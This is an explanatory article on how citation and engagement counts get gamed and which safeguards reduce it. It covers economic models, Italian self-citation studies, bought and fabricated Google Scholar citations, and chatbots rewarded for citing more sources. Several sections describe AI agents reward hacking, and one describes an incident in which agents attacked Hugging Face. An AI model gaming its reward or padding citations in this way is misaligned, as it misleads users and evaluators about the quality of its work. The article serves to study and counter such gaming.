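# Gaming rewards based on citations and engagement: how it works and what reduces it

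## What gaming a count means and when it pays

Many institutions reward useful work by counting something that tends to accompany it. Universities look at how often other scholars cite a researcher, open-source programmes give prizes for code contributions, online forums rank posts by votes, and companies train language models towards the answers that raters prefer. A count is easy to collect, and it lets a committee compare people whose work its members have no time to read. But the count can go up without the useful work it is meant to track. A citation index counts a reference the same way whether a researcher spent a week reading the paper and changed her argument because of it, or pasted the reference into a footnote in a few seconds without opening the paper.

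A citation or engagement count is a proxy metric, a count that stands in for the value one wants to reward. Gaming means raising a proxy metric without producing that value. A scholar who picks a fashionable topic because it attracts citations, and then writes something useful about it, is not gaming, because she has responded to the incentive much as her university hoped. Gaming is attractive because of the cost asymmetry, the difference in effort between raising a count by gaming and raising it by useful work.

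A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, and anyone with a library catalogue can expose it in minutes. A shallow citation refers to a real source that the citing text does not depend on, or that does not support its claim. Exposing it takes a reader who knows both texts, so checking it can take far more work than adding it did. Groups also game counts by forming citation rings, whose members cite one another. Each of these citations may look ordinary on its own.

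The trouble that follows is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his original claim that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about examinations in 1997. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and they expect the same to happen to the metrics universities use to evaluate science.

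Both wordings leave open how fast a measure fails and which measures hold up. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, retells a story that suggests part of the answer. Managers at a Soviet factory were judged by the number of shoes it made, so they began turning out large numbers of tiny ones, which use less leather. If small shoes had cost as much to make as large ones, the managers would have had little reason to switch, and the shoe count would have remained a decent measure of output.

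### The same problem in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, which is trained on preference judgements to score another model's outputs. An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually by following written instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge. Its score, another proxy metric, rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a response tries to manipulate its own evaluation. The instructions tell the judge to go by what the response does and to distrust any comments in it that explain the response.

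Machine-learning researchers call gaming "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is faulty, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a vulnerability in the environment lets the agent get it without doing the task. Pasting references into a footnote exploits a faulty reward, and the remedy is to change what earns credit. Breaking into the index to edit one's total exploits a vulnerability, which needs to be repaired.

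Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Call an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, π, and write J(π) for the reward that the policy earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (proxy reward 1, true reward 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (proxy reward 0, true reward 2). A citation count fails in the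 same way when it ranks a paper that forty authors cited without opening it above a paper that ten authors read and used.

The main result is that if the agent may choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, though natural ways of simplifying a reward often fail to produce them. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and that it will take extensive experiments to learn what makes hacking likely or severe in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and hacking appeared in five. In some experiments, both rewards rose at first, then the true reward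 collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so an evaluator who checked the proxy only in the early period would see no sign of a problem.

The formal definition establishes whether a count can be gamed, but whether an agent does game it depends on how easily the agent reaches the low-effort policy. Economists had studied that question with human agents for some time.

### Where effort goes when pay follows a measure

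Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. Incentive pay then affects how the worker divides attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. If the employer can count the goods but cannot judge their quality, a piece rate raises volume at the expense of quality. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores similarly argued that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the test.

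In the model, the worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer cannot. The best commission rate on task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the worker, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task grows more costly as the worker does more of it. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the subtraction makes the best rate fall as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. The rate can fall to zero or below even if the measure has no noise. A more accurate count of citations would therefore do nothing for the reading and refereeing that the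 count leaves out.

Their first proposition gives an extreme case of this. A homeowner hires a builder whose work is worthless without some attention to detail, which can't be measured. The builder willingly works up to a certain point for a fixed wage. Any bonus for something measurable, such as finishing on time, makes him give it all his attention, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. The argument assumes that people do some useful work without a reward for it. That is plausible for scholars and volunteer programmers, but much less so for an agent whose behaviour comes wholly from training on reward.

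A worker who makes more goods of lower quality still produces goods, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of gaming in the strict sense, in which a South Carolina teacher passed test answers to her pupils in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. In their model, when an agent can spend resources on manipulating the measure, the best incentive balances that waste against the real work it encourages. They also suggest remedies other than a weaker bonus. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first, or can restrict the activities that compete for the worker's time.

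Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when some scoring rule can induce a chosen kind of effort. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among actions. Each action raises one or more measured features at a known rate, and the evaluator sees only the features. The score may combine the features in any way, as long as raising a feature never lowers the score.

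The answer turns on what they call substitutability. Take one unit of the effort that the evaluator wants, and find the smallest amount of effort, spread over any actions, that raises every feature at least as much. If α_ki is the rate at which action k raises feature i, the substitutability of action j is

κ_j = the minimum of Σ_k y_k, subject to Σ_k α_ki·y_k ≥ α_ji for every feature i, with every y_k ≥ 0.

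κ_j can never exceed 1, because the agent can always replace a unit of the wanted effort with itself. If κ_j is below 1, the agent can match every feature with a smaller amount of other effort and use the rest to raise the score further. The agent then puts nothing into action j under any permitted rule. If κ_j equals 1, some permitted rule gets the agent to put effort into action j, and a weighted sum of the features is enough.

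Their classroom example shows that a grading scheme can encourage studying even when studying isn't the quickest way to raise any single mark. A teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Matching an hour of studying takes two thirds of an hour of cheating plus two thirds of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour, so suitable weights on the two marks will make a self-interested student study. If cheating and copying each added 5, matching it would take only 0.8 of an hour, and no weights would make the student study. Weights can work in the first case because studying raises both marks at once, while cheating and copying each raise only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a restaurant on a review site is in a similar position. It can buy reviews or pay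 people to check in, but better food raises both ratings and visits.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that the agent optimises perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes parts of this. It replaces the earlier model's linear costs with more general ones and lets agents misunderstand the rule. Its agents also work only until they are reasonably likely to pass, whereas agents in the earlier model always try to score higher. This makes the later model more like a promotion with a fixed threshold, and the earlier one more like a prize per citation.

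### Signals that cost the right people more

Another way to restore a measure is to attach a cost to it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this works. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see a signal the applicant chooses, such as education. The signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it costs everyone the same, they all make the same choice and the employer learns nothing. A costly signal is therefore one that is credible because it costs more to send without the quality it signals.

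Spence illustrates this condition with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A quantity y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so only the more productive workers get the education, which confirms the employer's belief that it indicates productivity.

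The signal can still be a waste. In this model education adds nothing to productivity, and raising y* above the lowest value that works only makes the productive group worse off. Without signals the employer would pay everyone a wage equal to average productivity. If the less productive make up under half of the population, that wage is above 1.5, the most a productive worker can keep after paying for the education, and everyone would be better off without the signal. Safeguards on counts risk the same kind of waste because they burden honest participants too.

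An argument from August 2026 extends the problem from single scoring rules to institutions. It starts by claiming that "reward hacking" is a misleading name, because training finds the maximum of the function the designers wrote, and the designers merely dislike where that maximum lies. A checker that compares answers with a key gives a stolen answer the same reward as a derived one. The motivating case is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On this account, the agents' tasks lacked necessary files, and the agents had no way to report the fault. Designers can close such loopholes one at a time, but each generation of models is better at finding new ones, and nobody can list in advance every act that should earn no reward.

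The proposed remedy resembles a legal system. An agent may appeal against an impossible task or a broken checker if it attaches evidence that is easy to verify and states how likely the appeal is to succeed. Training rewards the accuracy of that forecast. The checker keeps an archive of past hacks and writes new tests aimed at the agent's weak points. After the task, the agent makes a confession, which is rewarded separately. Reviewers that require more resources settle disagreements, with humans at the top, and random audits also cover cases where the agent and checker agree. The aim is to make hacking the system harder than doing the task, rather than easier. The scheme is speculative, has no experiment to support it, and depends on a final reviewer who can err like the others. Its point about missing information still applies well to people, since a committee that could completely specify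 good scholarship would not need to count citations.

### A worked example

To see how large a safeguard must be before gaming stops being worthwhile, consider a hypothetical scheme in which one credit is worth one unit of effort. An honest contribution takes 8 units of effort and earns 10 credits, a net gain of 2. A shallow citation takes 0.02 units and earns 1 credit. The effort needed for one honest contribution could therefore produce 400 shallow citations, which would earn 400 credits.

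Per unit of effort, honest work earns 1.25 credits and shallow citing earns 50, so 0.025 units of shallow citing earn as much as one unit of honest work. This ratio, the substitutability of honest effort, is far below the 1 that Kleinberg and Raghavan require, so no rule that pays by this count alone, and never pays less for a higher count, will lead a self-interested participant to do the honest work. Changing the value of a credit doesn't help, because it scales the rewards for both activities equally. Adding a second measure that gamers must raise separately would help only if matching one unit of honest work on that measure took at least 0.975 units of effort. The second measure would therefore have to be almost sound by itself, and the citation count would add very little.

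**A deposit.** One form of costly signal is a deposit that the participant loses if a check exposes the citation as shallow. Employers and e-mail services have their own versions of such charges, on applications and on messages. Let the check catch 5% of shallow citations, and let a caught citation earn nothing. With a deposit of D, the expected profit on a shallow citation is

0.95 × 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 × D,

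which turns negative once D exceeds 0.93/0.05 = 18.6 credits. A citation worth 1 credit needs a deposit of nearly 19, because the deposit has to make up for the nineteen times in twenty that the check misses.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of credits claimed. If it were a flat 18.6 per submission, a gamer could put ten shallow citations into one submission, face a single check with a 5% chance of catching them, and expect a profit of about 8.4. At 18.6 per credit, however, an honest contributor who claims 10 credits needs 186 spare credits to put down before she can start. If the check also flags 1% of honest work by mistake, she can expect to lose 1% of 196 credits (the deposit plus the payment), or 1.96, which cuts her expected profit from 2 to 0.04. Spence's condition holds here only because the check flags 5% of shallow work and 1% of honest work. If the two rates were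 equal, the deposit would not help the evaluator tell the groups apart.

**Depth weighting** credits a citation or contribution by how much it is used or supports, instead of counting each as one. A shallow citation earns less per unit of effort than honest work once its credit falls below 0.02 × 1.25 = 0.025. Between 0.02 and 0.025 it still makes a small profit, so a participant with time to spare might keep producing shallow citations. Below 0.02 it loses money.

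The method needs no deposits or waiting, but it depends on judging depth accurately. If a weighting gives zero to shallow citations but mistakes one in forty for real use and gives it full credit, the average credit for a shallow citation is 0.025, which is exactly the safeguard's threshold. Gamers will also learn which shallow citations look deep, and the error rate on those will be higher than the average. Honest contributions have a margin of 2 credits in 10, so a weighting that undervalues them by more than a fifth makes them not worth the effort.

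**Delayed payout** means paying only after a waiting period in which the contribution can be checked or prove useful. Companies similarly hold back shares from new employees, and some funders pay for results after the event. Suppose each round has an independent 5% chance of catching a shallow citation, and the scheme pays only if no check has caught it. After n rounds the citation is worth 0.95ⁿ credits on average, which falls below its cost of 0.02 credits when n reaches 77.

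The same 77-round delay also makes honest work not worth the effort. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, the share of honest contributors still in line for payment after 77 rounds is 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, so each expects 4.6 credits for 8 units of effort. Honest work stops being worth the effort after a delay of 22 rounds, when a shallow citation is still worth 0.32 credits, sixteen times the effort it takes. With these error rates, a longer delay drives out honest contributors well before it deters gamers. For honest contributors to break even after 77 rounds, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.29% per round. The calculation also treats a late credit as equal to an early one, which makes the scheme look better than it is, since people with rent to pay cannot wait as easily as people with savings.

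**Cross-round detection** means finding gaming from patterns over many rounds or years that no single act reveals. Suppose an account makes one shallow citation per round. Each citation carries a 5% chance that the pattern exposes the account, which then forfeits everything it holds. After n rounds, its expected take is n × 0.95ⁿ, which peaks at about 7 credits when n is 19 or 20 and then falls. The 18.6 figure from the deposit applies here too because the account's savings serve as its deposit. Once they pass 18.6 credits, the expected loss from another shallow citation exceeds the expected gain.

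Seven credits is a great improvement on 400, but only if the gamer has a single account. If new accounts are free and allow withdrawals at any time, the gamer can make one citation per account, withdraw the credits and open another. Eight units of effort are then enough to use 400 accounts, of which 380 on average escape detection, so the rule reduces the gamer's takings by just 5%. To prevent this, a new account has to cost about 7 credits. An honest newcomer, who earns 2 credits net from each contribution, would need four contributions to recover that. The rule can also discourage honest contributors with the longest records. With 1% false alarms and total forfeiture, a contributor who holds more than 190 credits can expect to lose more than they gain by contributing again.

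Three of these safeguards depend on how often a check catches a shallow citation. In the table, that rate varies while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%.

| Chance that a check catches a shallow citation | Deposit needed per credit | Rounds of delay needed | Honest contributors still in line for payment after that delay | Peak take of one account, in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 390 | 2% | 37 |
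| 5% | 18.6 | 77 | 46% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 18 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 6 | 94% | 0.5 |

At a catch rate of 20%, delay becomes workable by itself, since the honest contributor expects about 8.3 credits for 8 units of effort and a shallow citation earns less than the effort it takes. The lower rows are probably too favorable, because a check strict enough to catch half of all shallow citations would likely flag more than 1% of honest ones.

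## Academic citations: promotion thresholds in Italy and citations for sale

Italy is the best-documented case of a country that made a citation count a condition for promotion. In 2010 its government introduced the National Scientific Habilitation, a qualification that applicants for associate and full professorships must hold. *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2018) traces the reform to complaints about cronyism and local favouritism in academic hiring.

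*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes Italy's promotion rules. In the natural sciences and engineering, the national evaluation agency, ANVUR, counted a candidate's journal articles and citations and calculated her h-index. An h-index of 10 means that ten of her papers have at least ten citations each, but she does not have eleven papers with at least eleven each. In the humanities and social sciences, the agency counted publications, monographs and papers in approved journals, but not citations. A candidate had to pass a threshold on two of the three indicators for her field. The first thresholds were the medians for professors who already held the rank she sought. Five referees then made the final decision.

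ANVUR counted self-citations like any others, so a scientist could raise two of her three indicators, citations and h-index, by citing herself, without publishing any extra articles. Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example showed that a second measure helps when people gaming the system have to raise it separately, but self-citation raised both indicators at once with little effort.

The rules also put pressure on scientists who did not want to inflate their citation counts. ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round. If incumbents inflate their counts and the agency sets the thresholds by the median of those counts, the thresholds rise for everyone, including candidates who cite themselves no more than they used to.

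### Self-citations after the reform

Seeber and colleagues followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014 in genetics, psychiatry, managerial engineering and applied economics. The first three disciplines used citation thresholds. Applied economics did not, which makes it the comparison group, and self-citations there showed no significant increase. In the other disciplines, Seeber and colleagues attribute these increases to the habilitation procedure:

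| Discipline | Rank | Increase in self-citations | Extra self-citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | Assistant professor | 179% | 0.85 |
| Managerial engineering | Associate professor | 91% | 0.63 |
| Managerial engineering | Full professor | 43% | 0.55 |
| Psychiatry | Assistant professor | 73% | 1.88 |
| Psychiatry | Associate professor | 61% | 1.24 |
| Genetics | Assistant professor | 33% | 0.75 |

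Managerial engineering had the largest percentage increase, but its assistant professors started from only about half a self-citation per article. Assistant professors of psychiatry added more than twice as many self-citations per article. An editor would have no reason to object to one extra self-citation in a reference list, but 0.85 extra per article would add up to 17 over twenty articles.

In all three disciplines, the growth was stronger among scientists with relatively few citations. We would expect this from a fixed threshold, since extra citations are of little use to someone who has already passed it. There was also an increase among full professors of managerial engineering, who had no further rank to qualify for. This may be because members of the habilitation and recruitment committees had to pass thresholds of their own, a rule that Baccini and colleagues mention.

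A single comparison discipline makes it hard to rule out that applied economists differ from the others in some unrelated way. In *The practice of self-citations*, Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues (2020) examined 24 disciplines and found growth in self-citations in several of them, with a stronger causal link to the habilitation rules in 10. The reform seems to have changed behaviour in a good part of Italian science, but not all of it.

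### Italy's rising share of domestic citations

Self-citation rates cannot reveal scientists who agree to cite each other. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured self-reference for a whole country. They define a country's inwardness as

I = 100 × S/C,

where C is the number of citations that the country's papers receive and S is the number that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. S includes most authors' citations to themselves, any trades between Italian colleagues, and all the ordinary citations that Italians make to Italian work. Its level says little about gaming, because large countries naturally cite themselves more. Baccini and colleagues looked instead for a sudden change that other countries did not share.

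In data from the citation database Scopus, Italy's inwardness, the share of its citations that come from within the country, rose from 20.62% for papers published in 2000 to 30.73% for papers published in 2016. Between 2000 and 2008 it grew by 1.82 percentage points, close to the average of 1.24 for the eleven countries of the G10 group. Between 2008 and 2016 it grew by 8.29 points, while the group's average was 3.98 and the next largest increase was Germany's, at 5.47. Italy moved from sixth place in the group to second, behind the United States.

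Growth in international collaboration could also raise inwardness, the share of a country's citations that come from within that country. If an Italian and a French scientist write a paper together, every later citation from either country counts as domestic for both. Baccini and colleagues checked for this and found no unusual rise in Italian collaboration. By the end of the period, Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration and the highest inwardness among the European countries in the group.

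Italian scientists might also have moved into narrower topics, where they have fewer foreign colleagues to cite. Baccini and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence against this, but they consider it implausible because the specialisation would have had to begin in most fields at once, in Italy alone, just as the rules changed.

The Italian curve turns upwards around 2010, although the habilitation rules date from 2012. The study attributes this gap to its measure, which dates a citation by the year of the cited paper. A scientist who started citing herself more in 2012 would mostly have cited papers from the few years before, so the change appears in the figures for those years.

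A more basic objection is that national totals don't measure anyone's motives. Baccini and colleagues reply that domestic citations are either a normal by-product of research or strategic, so if the normal ones have not grown enough to account for the rise, the strategic ones must have grown. The argument is valid, but it depends on ruling out every innocent explanation, and they considered only two.

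The habilitation rules also do not easily explain one of their results. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields, including the arts and humanities and the social sciences, where citations did not count towards the qualification. Baccini and colleagues urge great caution about both fields, because Scopus misses many Italian books and articles in Italian. Another possible reason for the result is that Italy's national research assessments, which began in 2011, also graded articles largely by citation data.

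D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) examined the claim using a database of about 100,000 highly cited scientists worldwide, some 2,000 of them Italian. In Times Higher Education's *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations*, critics of the gaming explanation report no tangible change in self-citation among top scientists, but accept that young researchers hoping to qualify may have caused some increase. This is largely compatible with the finding by Seeber and colleagues that the growth was mainly among people who still had a threshold to pass. It suggests that "Italian scientists" is too broad a term for those who changed their behaviour.

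*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) extended the comparison to 50 countries and counted only citations received in the year of publication or the year after. Domestic shares measured this way fell over time in most countries, whereas the earlier study had found them rising throughout the G10. The difference may come from the time allowed for citations. In the earlier study, a paper from 2000 had about eighteen years to collect them and a paper from 2016 about two. If domestic citations tend to arrive sooner than foreign ones, recent papers would have higher domestic shares in every country. That would affect the general trend but not Italy's departure from it, and Italy was still one of twelve countries with anomalous trends in the later study. Baccini and Petrovich connect all twelve to policies that reward citations directly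 or indirectly.

They also used a narrower measure, which counts a citation only if one of the cited paper's authors in that country also wrote the citing paper. This removes the distortion from foreign co-authors but misses citation trades between colleagues who never write together. In Italy, the gap between the broad and narrow measures stayed about the same. If such trades had grown a lot, the gap should have widened, unless something else offset it. The Italian evidence for citation clubs is therefore weaker than the evidence for self-citation.

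### What excluding self-citations would leave open

Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the totals, which a database can do automatically. This would remove the behaviour that the Italian studies document best. It would also put some honest scientists at a disadvantage, since someone who spends twenty years on one problem has good reason to cite her earlier results and would lose more citations than a colleague who changes topic often.

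Excluding self-citations would still let a candidate trade citations with a colleague. To address this, Seeber and colleagues also propose giving repeated citations from the same author less and less credit. Two people would then gain less from trading, but a citation ring could respond by recruiting more members. The rule would also reduce the credit a scientist receives when another laboratory builds on their results for years, which looks like real use.

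Both rules rely on the people named on a paper having written it. That isn't a safe assumption on Google Scholar, a free search engine that also displays researchers' citation counts.

### What a citation costs

*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2012) describes how three Spanish researchers invented a colleague, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador, in April 2012. They wrote a short text in his name, padded it with material from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and divided it into six documents, each citing the same 129 papers by members of the group. This took less than half a day. They posted the documents on a University of Granada web page and expected 774 new citations.

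Google Scholar indexed the documents within a month. Delgado López-Cózar's citation count went from 862 to 1,297, Torres-Salinas's from 227 to 409, and Robinson-García's from 4 to 29. None of the new citations was formally a self-citation, because the author of the fakes was someone else. The researchers deleted the documents on 17 May, but the citations were still in their profiles on 29 May.

The fake citations raised the h-index less than the raw citation count. Torres-Salinas's h-index rose only from 9 to 11, because each paper received six fake citations and most papers were too far from the cut-off for six to matter. A more careful cheat would cite only the papers just below the cut-off. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues calculated that their fake citations would have raised one Spanish journal's h-index from 12 to 19 and moved it from 20th to 5th place among Spanish-language journals.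 The journal had 16 articles with 10 to 12 citations, so adding one to three citations to each could have changed its rank.

Google Scholar could still be fooled a decade later. In 2024 Reese Richardson and Nick Wise, who investigate research fraud, gave a cat named Larry a profile with an h-index of 11, compared with 9 for Torres-Salinas before the Granada experiment.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, first surveyed more than 30,000 staff at ten leading universities to find out whether people who hire scientists look at Google Scholar profiles. Most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those got the figures mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 people replied, about 2%, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

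The researchers then used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news by a fictional scientist at a fictional university. The papers cited one another, and some cited papers that did not exist. Three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, accepted them. Google Scholar credited the fictional scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked him 36th in the world for research on fake news. One of the servers, Authorea, removed the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

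arXiv, another preprint server, requires a new user to have an e-mail address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from an existing user. The team could not set up an account there. This works as a small costly signal: most working scientists already have such an address or know someone who can vouch for them, while an invented scientist has neither. It shuts out some real people too, such as independent researchers without contacts in the field.

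Ibrahim and colleagues also found a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. Posing as the fictional scientist, they bought 50 and gave the company ten of his papers to cite. Four papers containing the citations came out within 33 days and a fifth within 40. Four of the five were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry.

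The company did little to hide the citations it sold. In two of the five papers, the main text cited none of the entries in the bibliography. In the other three, 90%, 73% and 69% of the entries were never cited in the text. A simple program could catch this by checking that each entry in the bibliography is cited in the text. A seller could evade that check just as easily by having a language model write a sentence around each reference.

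Ibrahim and colleagues propose a measure of how concentrated a scientist's citations are. A scientist's c²-index is the largest n for which n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. Multiplying it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers gives an adjusted index. Four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. In a database of over 200 million papers, 14,441 scientists scored 2 or more. Ibrahim and colleagues treat a high score as a warning sign rather than proof, since one paper by other scientists may cite a pioneer dozens of times.

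The measure detects large purchases better than small ones. The 50 citations came from five papers that each cited the same ten works. Suppose a real scientist with 500 ordinary citations, none from a paper that cites her five times or more, bought the same package. Her c²-index would be 5 and her adjusted index 5 × 50/550, or about 0.45. That is far below the level that looks suspicious, though the 50 extra citations might be enough to get her over a promotion threshold.

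Counting only citations in a more selective database would be a stricter safeguard, but it would also penalize authors who had done nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five authors with suspicious profiles to five similar authors with ordinary ones. In each author's best year, switching from Google Scholar to Scopus removed 96% of the suspicious authors' citations and 43% of the ordinary authors' citations. The company also claimed that 14 of the 22 journals it used were in Scopus, so it could still sell citations after such a switch.

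### The machine-rephrased preprints

A network that came to light in 2026 made fake papers out of real research. *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, a Retraction Watch article reprinted in The Scientist, describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, looked up who had cited her and found what seemed to be a reworded copy of her own preprint. The copy's six listed authors did not exist. The text followed the original closely, as if someone had asked a chatbot to rephrase it, but the bibliography contained many unrelated references.

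O'Brien's co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, found that a researcher in China gained the most from these references. One of his conference papers had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. Liebel found the originals behind 15 fake papers on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. SSRN has since removed all 15. Liebel also opened the arXiv papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the researcher and found no reference to him in any of them.

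The researcher denies involvement. He says he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to remove the fakes. He suspects that someone whose name is spelled the same way impersonated him. A postgraduate student in Sydney, whom the fakes also cited often, denies responsibility too and asked SSRN to take down one of the fakes. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers.

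The denials matter because a safeguard that punishes the person whose citation count rises could punish someone who wasn't involved. Liebel and Baltes point out that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a colleague. At 6 dollars a citation, a rival could make an honest scientist look like a cheat for less than a conference trip costs. If she also forfeited a deposit when suspicious citations appeared, the rival would have a further reason to do it. Removing the citations, but not punishing the cited scientist without evidence that she was involved, avoids this. The drawback is that a buyer whose citations are caught then loses only what he paid.

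### Careless references by honest authors

A citation is fraudulent if it was bought or comes from a fake author, whatever the paper says. The Italian self-citations are harder to condemn, since the rules allowed them and any single one may be justified. Authors also add many shallow references without trying to raise anyone's count, because papers in the field usually cite them or a reviewer will expect them.

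Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, asked more than 9,000 authors in 15 fields how much particular references in their own papers had influenced them. Respondents said that 54% of the references had had little or no influence. This is not quite the share of shallow citations, because a reference can leave an author's thinking unchanged and still support the sentence it is attached to, and authors may not remember or admit what influenced them. The survey also could not show how often authors misreported the sources they cited.

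Still, a figure of this size makes shallow references nearly useless as evidence of fraud, because treating every uninfluential reference as a sign of cheating would implicate most of the scientific literature. Crude fakes have other signs, such as bibliographies that the text never mentions and dozens of references to one stranger's work.

The survey also gives some support to using citation counts. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely as others to have had a substantial influence, so a very high count usually reflects real use. Part of the reason may be that the count affects how people read. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that showing readers a low citation count made them think less of a paper, and that people read papers more superficially when they think less of them. A scientist who buys 50 citations may therefore also gain some careful readers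 and honest citations, which would remain in her count after a database removed the ones she bought.

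## AI answers judged by how many sources they cite

Many AI chatbots now search the web and cite sources in their answers. Developers train them on judgements, made by people or other language models, about which of two answers is better. If the judges favour answers with more sources without opening them, a model can earn a higher reward by citing more, whether or not the sources support what it writes.

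### How a vote becomes a reward

A judge sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks one. The usual way to turn many such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score of an answer. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time, and a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance. A reward model learns to give answers scores that fit the votes, and those scores become the chatbot's reward in training.

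Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more, then trained five models on part of the answers. Agreement with people rose by 9% to 12% in three models and fell slightly in the other two. Training on votes about citations can therefore change what a model does, though not reliably.

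A vote for an AI answer doesn't record why the person preferred it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, point out that many projects leave the judging criteria vague, especially when the judges are experts, and expect the reward model to infer them. The reward model can then learn to rely on citations even if they had no influence on the votes, if the answers people preferred for other reasons also tended to have more of them.

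A judge who never opens the sources gives an irrelevant reference as much credit as a supporting one. The irrelevant reference is also easier to produce, since the model can attach any page that its search returned. A writer who pastes in a footnote without reading the source saves effort in the same way, but training can repeat the shortcut across millions of answers.

### Search Arena: more citations, more votes

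From March to May 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a public website called Search Arena, where visitors put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations with 13 models and 12,652 votes, from users in 136 countries. Visitors could vote without clicking on the citations.

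The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for differences between the two answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a lead of one unit on the normalised citation measure raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 55%. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334. The association with citations was strongest for questions that called for analysis. It was not significant for requests for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because users can try the advice and see whether it works.

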